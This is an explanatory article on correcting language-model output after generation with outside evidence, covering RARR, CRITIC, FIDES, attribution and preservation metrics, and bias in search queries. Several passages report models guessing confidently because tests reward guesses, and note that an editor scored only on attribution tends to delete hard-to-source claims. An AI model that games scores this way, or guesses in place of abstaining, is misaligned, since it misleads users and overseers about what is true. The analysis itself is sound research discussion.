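# Correcting AI-written text after it is generated: RARR, CRITIC and revision with outside evidence

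## What it means to correct a text after generation, and how success is measured

Correcting a text after generation means taking a passage that a language model has produced, gathering outside evidence on its claims, and changing the parts that the evidence contradicts. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, usually produce fluent text whether or not it is true. The outside evidence can come from a search engine, from running code, or from a classifier that scores text for offensive language. Two reference points for the approach are RARR, which Google Research and two universities presented in 2022, and CRITIC, which came from Tsinghua University and Microsoft in 2023.

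Unsupported content, which most of the literature calls hallucination, is a statement in a model's output that the available evidence does not support. Attribution means that an identified source supports a text's content. A fully attributed text can still be wrong because its source may be wrong, and much of the difficulty in judging these methods comes from this difference between attribution and accuracy.

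### Why models produce unsupported content

A model first learns the general distribution of language from a large body of text (pretraining), then is trained further to be useful and reliable (post-training). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) identify a cause of false statements in each stage. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn, so if a person's birthday rarely appears in the training data, the model can do little better than produce a plausible date. Their analysis shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

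Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain in such cases. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. Developers who tune their models to these tests end up favouring guesses.

Part of the analysis bears directly on correction. Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with the simpler job of judging whether a given statement is valid, tested on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. Under mild conditions they show that

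$$\text{error rate in generating} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in judging}.$$

Generating text is in this sense harder than checking it, so a model that reviews its finished text may catch some of its errors. But if the model never learned a person's birthday, it can't verify the date by reviewing the text and needs outside evidence.

A model can still make mistakes when it is given the right information. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of how a model can favour an association that is common in its training data over a rarer one, even when the evidence in the prompt supports the rarer one.

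### Retrieving first, or checking afterwards

The usual remedy is to fetch documents before the model writes. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method from 2020, a search component picks passages from an index and passes them to the model with the user's question. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) gives the common argument for retrieving first, which is that grounding an answer in established sources should keep the model from inventing things where that would do harm, and lets readers verify the result. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot have this kind of retrieval built in and attach links to their statements.

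*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) observes that retrieval reduces invented content but does not eliminate it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems that plan their own searches, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% for legal research tools, contrary to their vendors' claims. It explains that hallucinations can occur when the retrieved passages are on topic but lack the needed fact, when they conflict with one another, or when the model overlooks material in the middle of a long input. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which retrieval-augmented models added information that no retrieved document contained, ignored the documents altogether, or contradicted them. It also notes that developers might not want to eliminate this behavior, because a model that sometimes disregards its documents copes better when the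 search returns bad ones.

Standard RAG also needs an additional mechanism to show readers which document supports which sentence, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers. The presence of citations is a poor guide to their quality. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports with inline citations and found that deeper searching consistently lowered factual accuracy, while surface-level measures of the citations stayed stable.

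Checking a text after it is generated allows a separate search for each name, date and figure in the draft, whereas a search before generation can use only the user's question. The checker also needs no access to the inside of the model that wrote the draft, so it can work on the output of any model or on text written by a human. However, checking takes extra computation, and the correction may introduce new errors. Researchers have so far put much more work into retrieving first. Of the approaches that use external sources, Schreieder and colleagues count 58% that retrieve before generation and 18% that look for evidence afterwards. A system can also do both, retrieving evidence before it writes and checking the draft afterwards.

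### RARR, CRITIC and the fact-checking they grew out of

RARR stands for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision. A language model first generates questions that cover the claims in a finished passage. RARR searches the web for each question and keeps an evidence snippet, a few consecutive sentences that bear on the question. An agreement model then checks whether the snippet contradicts the passage on that question. If it does, an edit model changes the passage as little as possible to make it agree with the snippet. The user receives the revised text with an attribution report, which is a short list of snippets. In Gao and colleagues' main tests, RARR raised attribution on every set of passages while leaving most of the wording unchanged.

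*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) uses a wider range of evidence. A model drafts an answer, checks it with a tool, and writes a critique of the answer that includes what the tool returned. The model then uses the critique to rewrite the answer. Each pass of verifying and correcting is called a round, and the system can run several. The tool is a search engine for factual questions, a code interpreter for programs and a toxicity scorer for offensive text. Gou and colleagues found that self-correction without any tool brought modest gains and sometimes made the output worse.

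Both systems descend from automated fact-checking, which began with claims made by people. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) released 185,445 short claims, which annotators had produced by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information to decide. Under the guidelines, they were to choose the third label for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when given a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships. Any corrector must make the same distinction, since evidence that merely fails to confirm a statement is not a reason to change it.

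The baseline system for FEVER found documents, selected sentences from them, and judged the claim against those sentences, a sequence that RARR still roughly follows. It assigned the right label to 50.91% of claims, where guessing would give about 33%. When Thorne and colleagues also required the right evidence for supported and refuted claims, the figure dropped to 31.87%, because the system had labeled some claims correctly without finding adequate evidence.

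A verdict on a claim doesn't correct it, so Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, proposed rewriting the claim. The result must be intelligible, be supported by the retrieved evidence, and repair the actual error. They illustrate the last requirement with the claim that France is in South America. Replacing it with "France is a republic" would be fluent and easy to support, but it wouldn't correct the location. The right output is that France is in Europe. Their system learned from fact-checking data by using evidence to restore blanked-out words. Human raters accepted its corrections for 24% of claims when it had to retrieve the evidence itself. A version trained on reference corrections and given the correct evidence reached 69%. The RARR literature calls this editor EFEC and uses it for comparison.

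*LaMDA* (2022), which describes a Google dialogue model, extended revision to text that a model had generated itself. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the draft reply included the claim that she had inspired the painter Miró. The dates make this implausible, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. A research step searched for the two names together and found a museum page with nothing about such an influence. The final reply replaced the claim with a linked statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. It also dropped the draft's remarks about her later and earlier work. Such losses hardly matter in a chat, but they do in a paragraph that someone wants to keep, and RARR addresses this problem by emphasizing leaving the text alone.

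LaMDA learned to revise from about 40,000 dialogue turns in which paid workers had looked up claims and rewritten replies. RARR and CRITIC replace most of this training with prompting. In few-shot prompting, the developer puts a few worked examples, each an input with its desired output, before a new input, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. RARR uses five to ten manually written examples for each prompted step. Chain-of-thought prompting adds intermediate reasoning to the examples so that the model writes out its steps before its conclusion. For instance, RARR's agreement model writes which answer the passage implies and which answer the snippet implies before it writes a verdict. Prompting makes a corrector easy to build and to adapt to a new kind of text, but it also makes the quality of every step depend on the underlying model.

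### The task and its measures

In the task Gao and colleagues define, the input is a passage $x$ from any text-generating system. The output is a revised passage $y$ and an attribution report $A = \{e_1, \ldots, e_M\}$, where each $e$ is an evidence snippet. They cap $M$ at five because they checked 30 examples by hand and found that five snippets were enough for full support. A revision is good if the snippets in $A$ support much of $y$ and much of $x$ survives in $y$.

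The measure of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement $s$ is "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS) if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source material the system provides. Suppose $s$ is that George Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out, and P is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but a listener can easily work it out from the dates and would accept the statement as according to P. If the system wrote only "he was 25 years old", the rater first uses the conversation to fill in who "he" is and which moment is meant, then judges the completed statement.

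In the original scheme a text passes or fails as a whole. Gao and colleagues score each sentence instead, 1 if the evidence supports all of it and 0 otherwise, and take the average over the $|y|$ sentences of the revision:

$$\text{Attr}_{\text{AIS}}(y, A) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{s \in y} \text{AIS}(s, A).$$

The instructions to raters are strict. A sentence in one example passage names the South Carolina Gamecocks as winners of the 2017 women's college basketball tournament. One snippet reports that the Gamecocks beat Mississippi State for their first national championship, but it doesn't name the year or the event. Another gives the dates and venue of the 2017 tournament without naming a winner. Raters must mark the sentence as unsupported because neither snippet establishes it alone.

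Human judgement is slow, so during development Gao and colleagues used an automatic approximation, auto-AIS. It relies on an entailment model, a classifier trained to estimate the probability that one text implies another. Writing $\text{NLI}(e, s)$ for the probability that snippet $e$ implies sentence $s$, they compute

$$\text{Attr}_{\text{auto}}(y, A) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{s \in y} \max_{e \in A} \text{NLI}(e, s).$$

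For auto-AIS, a separate model first rewrites the sentences so that pronouns and similar references make sense out of context. Each sentence then gets the score of its best snippet. These automatic scores correlate with human ones at 0.74, which is high enough to guide development, but auto-AIS tends to pass sentences that humans mark as unsupported.

Preservation, the extent to which the original's intent and wording survive, has two components. For intent, raters compare the two passages and judge whether the revision keeps the original's purpose completely, somewhat or not at all; $\text{Pres}_{\text{intent}}$ is 1 for "completely" and 0 for anything less. The instructions tell them to ignore differences in factual detail. Two passages that give the British health service's budget as £176.5bn and £118bn count as very similar, since both explain how the service gets its money and how much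 it has. For wording, Gao and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

$$\text{Pres}_{\text{Lev}}(x, y) = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x, y)}{\text{length}(x)},\ 0\right).$$

The product of the two is the combined score, $\text{Pres}_{\text{comb}} = \text{Pres}_{\text{intent}} \cdot \text{Pres}_{\text{Lev}}$, which falls to zero as soon as the revision departs from the original intent. A harmonic mean then joins attribution and preservation into one figure:

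$$\text{F1}_{\text{AP}} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Attr} \cdot \text{Pres}}{\text{Attr} + \text{Pres}}.$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system cannot offset a very poor score on one with an excellent score on the other. The RARR paper calculates F1_AP in two ways, and the results are not comparable. One calculation combines the human attribution scores with $\text{Pres}_{\text{comb}}$, and the other combines auto-AIS with $\text{Pres}_{\text{Lev}}$ alone.

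### One wrong year

A two-sentence passage in the RARR paper shows how attribution is measured. The first sentence names Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur as the head of India's 7th central pay commission, and the second says the commission was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016. According to a snippet RARR found, the commission, chaired by Justice A. K. Mathur, began in February 2014 and submitted its report on November 19, 2015. The snippet supports the first sentence. It also supports the year of creation in the second, but not the year of the report, so the second sentence scores zero because a sentence earns credit only if all of it is supported. The passage's attribution score before editing is therefore 50%.

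RARR changed 2016 to 2015. Both sentences now have support, so attribution rises to 100%. The edit replaces one character in a 131-character passage, so $\text{Pres}_{\text{Lev}}$ is $1 - 1/131 \approx 0.992$, and the intent is plainly the same. F1_AP is about 0.996.

EFEC reduced the same passage to the single statement that the 7th central pay commission in India was created in 2014. The statement is true and fully supported, but it omits the chairman and the report. Raters gave it zero for preservation, so its F1_AP is also zero, even though EFEC tied with RARR on attribution.

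Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an editor that replaces the passage with the text of a retrieved document. Every sentence of the output then appears word for word in the evidence, so attribution is 100%, whatever the document is about. The preservation score penalizes this because a retrieved document is usually much longer than the passage, so the number of character edits exceeds the passage's length and $\text{Pres}_{\text{Lev}}$ falls to its minimum of zero. One sentence is easier to support than three, so an editor that optimizes only for attribution will tend to cut claims that are hard to source, even if no one designed it to.

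At the opposite extreme, an editor that changes nothing has perfect preservation. On the pay-commission passage, with the same snippet in its report, it would reach an F1_AP of 0.667 while leaving the wrong year in place. An F1_AP score is therefore of little use without the untouched text's score for comparison.

### What the scores leave out

A statement can be supported by a source and still be false. Rashkin and colleagues therefore avoid judging whether a statement is factual and leave the quality of the source to other measures. Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" for the same reason. How much this matters depends on which sources the search returns. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims about five misinformation-prone topics. Perplexity drew on the most credible sources, while GPT-4o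 cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. An attribution score would rate a sentence supported by a conspiracy site as highly as one supported by an encyclopedia. RARR lets its operator restrict the search to a chosen collection of sources, so that a person decides which sources to trust.

The score also doesn't reflect disagreement among sources. If one snippet supports a sentence and another contradicts it, raters should mark the sentence as supported. Gao and colleagues call this definition permissive and acknowledge that some applications would need a stricter one, which requires supporting sources and no contradicting ones. The stricter definition seems the only sensible one for contested medical or historical claims.

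Some sentences, on the other hand, are scored too low. "I agree" needs no source, yet it counts in the average as an unsupported sentence. The groundedness measure in *LaMDA* counts only responses that make claims about the external world, but someone has to decide which ones do. Gao and colleagues count every sentence, which is simpler but lowers their scores for conversational or opinionated text.

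The preservation score would barely drop if a corrector changed a right year to a wrong one, because raters ignore factual detail and the Levenshtein distance counts changed characters without regard to meaning. Only the attribution score could reflect the error, and it would not if the wrong year came from a retrieved page. A passage that rests on a false premise needs heavy rewriting, which lowers its preservation score even when the changes are justified. The equal weight that F1_AP gives to attribution and preservation is a choice. Gao and colleagues suggest that in a dialogue, where many different replies would do, one might reasonably give up preservation for better support.

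### Does a source found afterwards explain anything?

A more basic objection is that a citation can be correct without being faithful. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to produce it. For example, a model asked for Germany's capital may answer "Berlin" from memory and then attach a retrieved document that happens to support the answer. Its output would be identical if it had taken the answer from the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they describe methods that look for sources after writing as "unfaithful to the model by design". On this view, an attribution report doesn't explain why the model made its claim, and a reader who treats it as an explanation trusts the model for a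 bad reason.

The charge is accurate, but the same paper shows that retrieving first does not guarantee faithfulness either. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for answering from retrieved documents. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, added each phrase to the end of a different document that otherwise had no bearing on the claim, and ran the question again. Among the cases where the same statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was chosen at random and 57% of the time when the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it.

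Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Pasting four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon moved the citation to the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved in this way for roughly one cited sentence in seven on questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for about 3% on a set drawn from other web text. The control confirmed that the planted words caused the shift. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that its meaning is less certain, because citing a passage that now contains the words could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. Their lower rate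 comes from a different model and a different way of counting, so it does not refute the 57%, but the higher figure is best read as the upper end for one model in one condition.

One reply to this objection is that RARR provides its snippets as evidence for checking a claim, not as the claim's origin. Someone who wants to know when the pay commission reported can find the date in the snippet and doesn't need to know where the model first got 2016. The reply is weaker for someone who wants to know how far to trust the model on the next question, or who must explain how a legal or medical answer was produced. A supporting source found later can reassure these readers without giving them that information.

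Revision also complicates the objection in a way that Wallat and colleagues' classification of methods does not capture. RARR's edit model changed 2016 to 2015 because the snippet it was given disagreed with the text, so the source very probably did cause that one year to be written. The sentence about Justice Mathur, which RARR left unchanged, has a source that agrees with it but played no part in its writing. The attribution report does not show which of the two sentences was revised to match its source.

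## Choosing what to check and finding evidence

RARR can correct a wrong date only if its search returns a page with the right one. The search results depend partly on the questions RARR generates about the passage. Gao and colleagues used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to write these questions.

### From a passage to questions

The prompt for this step contains six worked examples, each a short passage followed by the questions someone might google to verify it. According to one passage, the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep to prevent a buildup of mucus, which is called the nasal cycle. The four questions after it are whether the nose switches, how often, why, and what the nasal cycle is. According to another passage, Britain's Labour Party suspended the politician Kelvin Hopkins for belonging to the Conservative Party. The only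 question after it is why Labour suspended him, with the passage's reason left out.

Most of the example questions work this way. The one about how often the nostrils switch doesn't mention 45 minutes, and the one about where the Stanford Prison Experiment took place doesn't mention the building named in the passage. The prompt has no instruction to ask neutral questions, so the model has to copy the pattern from the examples.

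A single attempt at generating questions can miss a claim, so Gao and colleagues sample the model three times, with some randomness in its output, and pool the questions. They inspected 40 passages by hand and found that the questions covered every aspect of the text for more than 80% of them. For a reply in a dialogue, the prompt also includes the earlier turns, since the reply may not make sense without them.

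### From web pages to snippets

For each question, RARR retrieves five pages from Google Search. It slides a four-sentence window down each page to produce candidate snippets, breaking at headings so that no snippet spans two sections. A relevance model, much smaller than PaLM and trained on search questions paired with passages, scores how relevant each snippet is to the question, and RARR keeps only the highest-scoring one. Results with Microsoft's Bing were within 1% of those with Google.

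Keeping one snippet per question saves compute, but the ranking then determines which source the agreement model receives. If the second-ranked snippet contradicts the top-ranked one, RARR discards it without detecting the disagreement.

### Which snippets go into the report

A passage with ten questions can produce ten snippets, while the attribution report holds at most five. RARR selects the set $A$ that best covers the questions $q_1, \ldots, q_N$:

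$$\text{Cover}(A, q_{1:N}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{e \in A} S_{\text{relevance}}(q_i, e).$$

RARR scores a possible report by taking the highest relevance score among its snippets for each question and adding these scores up. A second snippet on the same point therefore adds little. Suppose there are three questions and room for two snippets. Snippet A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on the three questions, snippet B scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and snippet C scores 0, 0 and 0.7. A and B have the highest individual totals, but together they score only 1.8 because neither is very relevant to the third question. A and C together score 2.4, so RARR would choose them. It can try every combination to find the best set because ten snippets form only 252 groups of five.

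The formula gives higher scores to more relevant snippets, whether or not they support the revised text. A snippet that gives a different year from the revised text can be just as relevant to the question "When did the commission report?" as one that gives the same year. If the agreement model misses the conflict, the snippet can appear in the report as if it supported the sentence it contradicts.

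### Questions, sentences or the whole passage

Writing questions takes several calls to a large model, so Gao and colleagues tried simply using each sentence of the passage, or the whole passage, as the query. They tested these queries on PaLM's answers to factual questions from Natural Questions, PaLM's written-out reasoning on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, and dialogue replies from LaMDA. The table shows the scores on the factual answers, with attribution measured by auto-AIS. The last column is calculated from the first and gives the F1_AP of an editor that changes nothing.

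| Search query | Attribution before editing | Attribution after editing | Wording preserved | F1_AP | F1_AP if left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated questions | 45.6 | 54.9 | 89.6 | 68.1 | 62.6 |
| Each sentence | 49.1 | 52.1 | 97.0 | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| Whole passage | 45.4 | 47.2 | 98.4 | 63.8 | 62.4 |

Using the whole passage as the search query worked badly, even though RARR kept three snippets for it instead of one. The results tended to miss the parts of the passage that most needed checking.

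Using each sentence as a search query scores almost as well on F1_AP as asking questions, but editing then improves attribution much less. Sentence queries found more pages that agreed with the draft, so attribution was higher before editing and the editor had little to change. Editing raised attribution by 3.0 points with sentence queries and 9.3 points with questions. On the reasoning passages, sentence queries scored slightly higher on F1_AP, 61.2 to 60.0, although editing raised attribution by only 0.6 points, compared with 7.5 for questions.

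On the dialogue replies, using the sentences themselves as search queries raised attribution from 19.0 to 19.6, while using generated questions raised it from 18.8 to 29.4. A reply full of pronouns probably makes a poor search query, and the question generator can replace the pronouns with names from earlier turns.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that sentence queries benefited from the style of the drafts. Many of PaLM's factual answers read like Wikipedia, so searching for a sentence from one easily leads to a Wikipedia article with similar wording. They tested this by removing Wikipedia from the search results. F1_AP fell by 7.5 points with sentence queries and 3.8 with questions on the factual answers, and by 4.5 and 2.4 on the reasoning passages. Questions are therefore safer for a company searching its own documents, whose wording may be nothing like the model's.

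A smaller model can write the questions, with some loss in performance. When a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM wrote them and the large version still did the editing, attribution after editing on the factual answers was practically unchanged at 54.6. Gao and colleagues call the overall loss relatively small, but on the reasoning passages the gain from editing shrank from 7.5 points to 3.5.

### California's peaches

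One draft in the RARR paper states that Georgia is known as the Peach State but California produces the most peaches. A search for the sentence itself found an article that repeated the claim. A search for the generated question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article stating that South Carolina had replaced California as the top producer. RARR had to edit the sentence to match the newer article, which lowered its preservation score, so searching with the question resulted in a lower F1_AP than searching with the sentence.

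Gao and colleagues use the example to warn about confirmation bias, because a search for a claim tends to return pages that agree with it. They also conclude that attribution can't measure correctness. The example supports that conclusion better than they seem to have realized, because the newer article was wrong. According to the US Department of Agriculture, California harvested 475,000 tons of peaches in 2022, South Carolina 67,400 and Georgia 24,800. The California Department of Food and Agriculture's *Celebrating California Peaches on National Peach Day* (2026) reports that California was still first in 2025, with about 528,000 tons. The article may have garbled the fact that South Carolina grows more peaches than Georgia.

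The neutral question thus led RARR to replace a true statement with a false one and attach a source to it. Searching for claims word for word isn't the solution, since that would have protected a false claim just as well. A neutral question is more likely to reveal that sources disagree, but RARR still has to decide which source is right, and it has only the top snippet to go on. Several snippets for the same question might well have included the official figures.

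### Neutral queries since RARR

Some newer systems deliberately word their search queries neutrally. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator for the long reports that AI research agents write. To measure factual accuracy, it extracts the 30 most important claims in a report and writes several "neutralized" queries for each. For a claim that inflation dropped to 2%, it would search for the current inflation rate without mentioning the drop or the figure. It then collects passages that confirm the claim in one pass over the results and passages that contradict it in another. A judge model reads both sets and labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

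To test the evaluator, Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with a true version and a plausible false one, and gave every version a source that agreed with it. As they swapped more false claims into the set, DREAM's factuality score fell steadily, while an existing benchmark that only compares claims with their cited pages gave the same score throughout. The test is good evidence for searching beyond the citations. It is weaker evidence for neutral wording, because the researchers didn't run the same evaluator with queries that repeat the claim.

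Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, come closer to isolating the effect of wording. They studied HerO, a fact-checking system in which a language model writes an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim and uses it as the search text. For each of 500 claims, they had the model write one article in support, one against and one balanced. The supporting and opposing articles led to quite different evidence, with only 42% of all documents returned by either search appearing in both. Yet the final verdicts stayed fairly stable. One plausible reason is that HerO bases its verdict on several pieces of evidence, so losing some of them matters less than it would for RARR, which uses a single snippet per question.

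Better wording alone may not fix a corrector's search queries, because the model writing them has already read the draft. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a wrong answer in the prompt changes how a model searches. They built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, so that models couldn't rely on memory, and asked questions with and without a wrong guess from the user. For GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, two OpenAI models, the guess cut the share of runs in which the search found any contrary document by 55.5 and 41 percentage points, respectively. Both models' accuracy dropped by more than 40 points. The share of runs that found contrary evidence fell by 9.5 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and by almost nothing for the remaining six models with usable results.

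GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found the contrary evidence about as often with the wrong guess as without it, but the guess still lowered their accuracy by more than 20 points. Keyword search in a fictional world differs greatly from searching the web, and a user's guess isn't quite the same as a finished draft. Still, the large effect on two recent models is a reason not to assume that a capable model will search neutrally without being told to. One could also hide the claimed value from the model that writes the query, though Xiao and Yu didn't test this.

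### Searching for single facts

RARR's questions have also been criticized for missing facts or straying from the text. In *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer about Mount Rainier, a volcano in the United States. The answer places it in Oregon and adds that "it" is among the world's most dangerous volcanoes because so many people live nearby. A question-based system asked how tall the mountain is, which the answer never mentions, and didn't ask why it is dangerous.

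In their system, FIDES, a language model first splits the answer into sentences and replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, so that "it" becomes "Mount Rainier". The model then breaks each sentence into single facts, and FIDES uses each fact itself as a search query. It then largely follows RARR, retrieving five pages per query from Bing, reading them in four-sentence windows and keeping one snippet per fact. If a snippet contradicts a fact, the system edits the answer; in the example, it changes the volcano's location from Oregon to Washington State. Finally, it groups the snippets by sentence, so that two sources can jointly support a sentence containing two facts.

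Yan and colleagues argue that auto-AIS rewards a system for piling up evidence, because extra snippets can never lower a sentence's score. They treat auto-AIS as a measure of recall and add a measure of precision. A snippet counts as noise if it supports none of the sentences in the answer. Precision is the share of the evidence, counted in tokens (the word pieces that language models process), that isn't noise:

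$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{tokens in snippets that support at least one sentence}}{\text{tokens in all snippets}}.$$

If a report contains a 100-token snippet that supports a sentence and a 300-token snippet that supports nothing, precision is 0.25. Human judgements on 50 samples from each of three test sets correlated with precision at 0.81 to 0.90 and with recall at 0.54 to 0.75.

They also reran RARR on their own test questions, 150 from each set. The table gives the results with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. WebQSP and Mintaka questions can be answered from a structured database of facts, while HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several documents.

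| Test set | RARR: attribution before → after editing | FIDES: attribution before → after editing | RARR: precision after editing | FIDES: precision after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 0.619 → 0.645 | 0.801 → 0.799 | 0.618 | 0.862 |
| Mintaka | 0.539 → 0.624 | 0.671 → 0.684 | 0.546 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 0.508 → 0.556 | 0.665 → 0.681 | 0.514 | 0.751 |
| StrategyQA | 0.281 → 0.325 | 0.479 → 0.490 | 0.292 | 0.583 |
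| HotpotQA | 0.384 → 0.519 | 0.608 → 0.617 | 0.422 | 0.675 |

FIDES scores higher on attribution before editing than RARR does after editing on all five datasets. Editing barely changes FIDES's score. The largest gain is 0.016, and the score drops slightly on WebQSP. So its advantage comes mostly from how it splits the answer and retrieves evidence.

Yan and colleagues' ablations help to separate the effects of these components. When they replaced the facts with generated questions but still grouped the snippets, attribution after editing dropped by 0.077 to 0.186, depending on the test set. Leaving pronouns unresolved lowered attribution by at most 0.017, though it lowered precision by more. The grouping complicates the comparison with RARR. If the entailment model is given all the snippets for a sentence together, as the paper's notation implies, a sentence can get a score that no single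 snippet would justify, whereas RARR's human raters had to find full support in one snippet. FIDES also doesn't limit its report to five snippets.

With Google's Gemini 1.0 as the underlying model, however, RARR finished with higher attribution than FIDES on two sets of multi-step questions, HotpotQA (0.656 to 0.587) and MuSiQue (0.591 to 0.526). RARR started lower on both and overtook FIDES through editing.

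FIDES may edit so little because its searches find pages that repeat the original mistake. A single fact used as a query is still an assertion, much like the sentences that Gao and colleagues tried as queries, and attribution again starts high and changes little. FIDES would search for "California produces the most peaches" and could easily find a page that makes the same claim. Yan and colleagues blame a verifier that misses fine-grained errors and an editor that makes bad changes. Both may be true, but attribution scores can't show how often the search found pages that agreed with a mistake. The Mount Rainier example shows that a query containing an error can still find the correction, at least for a well-known subject.

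Features of two related systems could improve on this. *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering* (2024) also splits answers into single facts, but its verifier can label evidence irrelevant, and the system then searches again. FIDES's verifier can report only conflict or no conflict, so an irrelevant page counts as no conflict. In *JointCQ* (2025), one model writes self-contained claims and a separate search query for each. A system could therefore check a complete fact while using a neutral question to search for evidence.

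### Claims that search handles badly

RARR's search worked best for distinct, named things such as films, major events and people. It did worse on general objects and abstract claims. Gao and colleagues give the example "Video games require electricity." People rarely write down something so obvious, so the search returns pages on related subjects that don't include the claim. The researchers suspect that much of the remaining improvement in attribution would come from better research.

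A search can also find the wrong person when several people share a name. One news summary in RARR's tests reported that a man named John Doe was left homeless when storms hit Staten Island. The question generator may produce a question about where John Doe lives, and the search then finds pages about a different John Doe. This is one reason RARR scored poorly on news summaries, which are often about people and events that few pages cover.

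Here RARR's question leaves out too much. Omitting the claimed value keeps the search neutral, but omitting the storm and Staten Island removes the details that identify the man. FIDES would probably keep those details because its queries are whole facts, but it would then be searching for the claim itself. A better question would be "What happened to John Doe in the Staten Island storms?" RARR's six examples don't show the model how to write such a question, because their subjects, such as the Stanford Prison Experiment and the song "Time of My Life", can be identified by name alone.

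## Deciding whether the evidence contradicts the text

For each question, RARR has one snippet, and the agreement model decides whether it gives a reason to change the text. This model is PaLM again with a different prompt. It reads the question, the snippet and the current passage, including any edits made because of earlier snippets. It works out which answer the passage and the snippet each imply, then writes whether they agree. RARR calls the edit model only if they disagree.

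### Comparing two answers

The first worked example in the prompt reuses the nasal-cycle passage, which gives 45 minutes as the time between nostril switches. The question is how often nostrils switch, and the article snippet gives an average of about two hours, based on a small 2016 study in PLOS One. In the example's reasoning, the switching time is about two hours, not 45 minutes, so the article disagrees with the passage.

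The question limits the comparison to one point. The passage also explains why the nose switches, and the snippet adds details about congestion, but neither affects the answer to "how often". But if a snippet contradicts the passage on some other point, RARR catches the error only when another question covers that point and leads to a suitable snippet.

Gao and colleagues wrote eight examples for this prompt, four with agreement and four with disagreement. Two have questionable labels. In one, the passage dates the roots of social work to the 1800s and the snippet dates them to the 1880s. The label is disagreement, although the 1880s fall within the 1800s. In the other, the passage names Michael Lloyd as the producer of the song "Time of My Life". The label is agreement, although the snippet mentions only a remix by "producer Michael Lloyd". A prompted model copies the patterns in its examples,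 so these two could make it too strict about dates and too lenient about credits.

RARR samples only one verdict for each snippet, with some randomness, so a verdict that is wrong by chance goes uncorrected unless a later snippet covers the same point.

### Support, contradiction and silence

A snippet can support a claim, contradict it or not address it. For the claim about 45 minutes, a snippet that gives 45 minutes supports it, one that gives two hours contradicts it, and one that describes the nasal cycle without any timing does not address it. RARR's agreement model has only two verdicts, so it must classify the third kind of snippet as either agreeing or disagreeing. RARR is designed to leave the text alone unless the snippet disagrees, but none of the eight examples shown to the model includes a snippet that doesn't address the claim.

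There are good reasons to leave a claim unedited when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. Some true claims are so obvious that a search finds no support for them, and some sentences need no source, so deleting everything unsupported would remove much that is true. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RARR tends to preserve claims it cannot attribute, including some hallucinations it should remove.

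The rule works best for wrong details about real things. If a model gives the wrong year for a real report, pages about the report will probably give the right one. But if the model invents a report, hardly anyone will have written a page saying it doesn't exist, so RARR finds no contradiction and leaves the invented report in the text.

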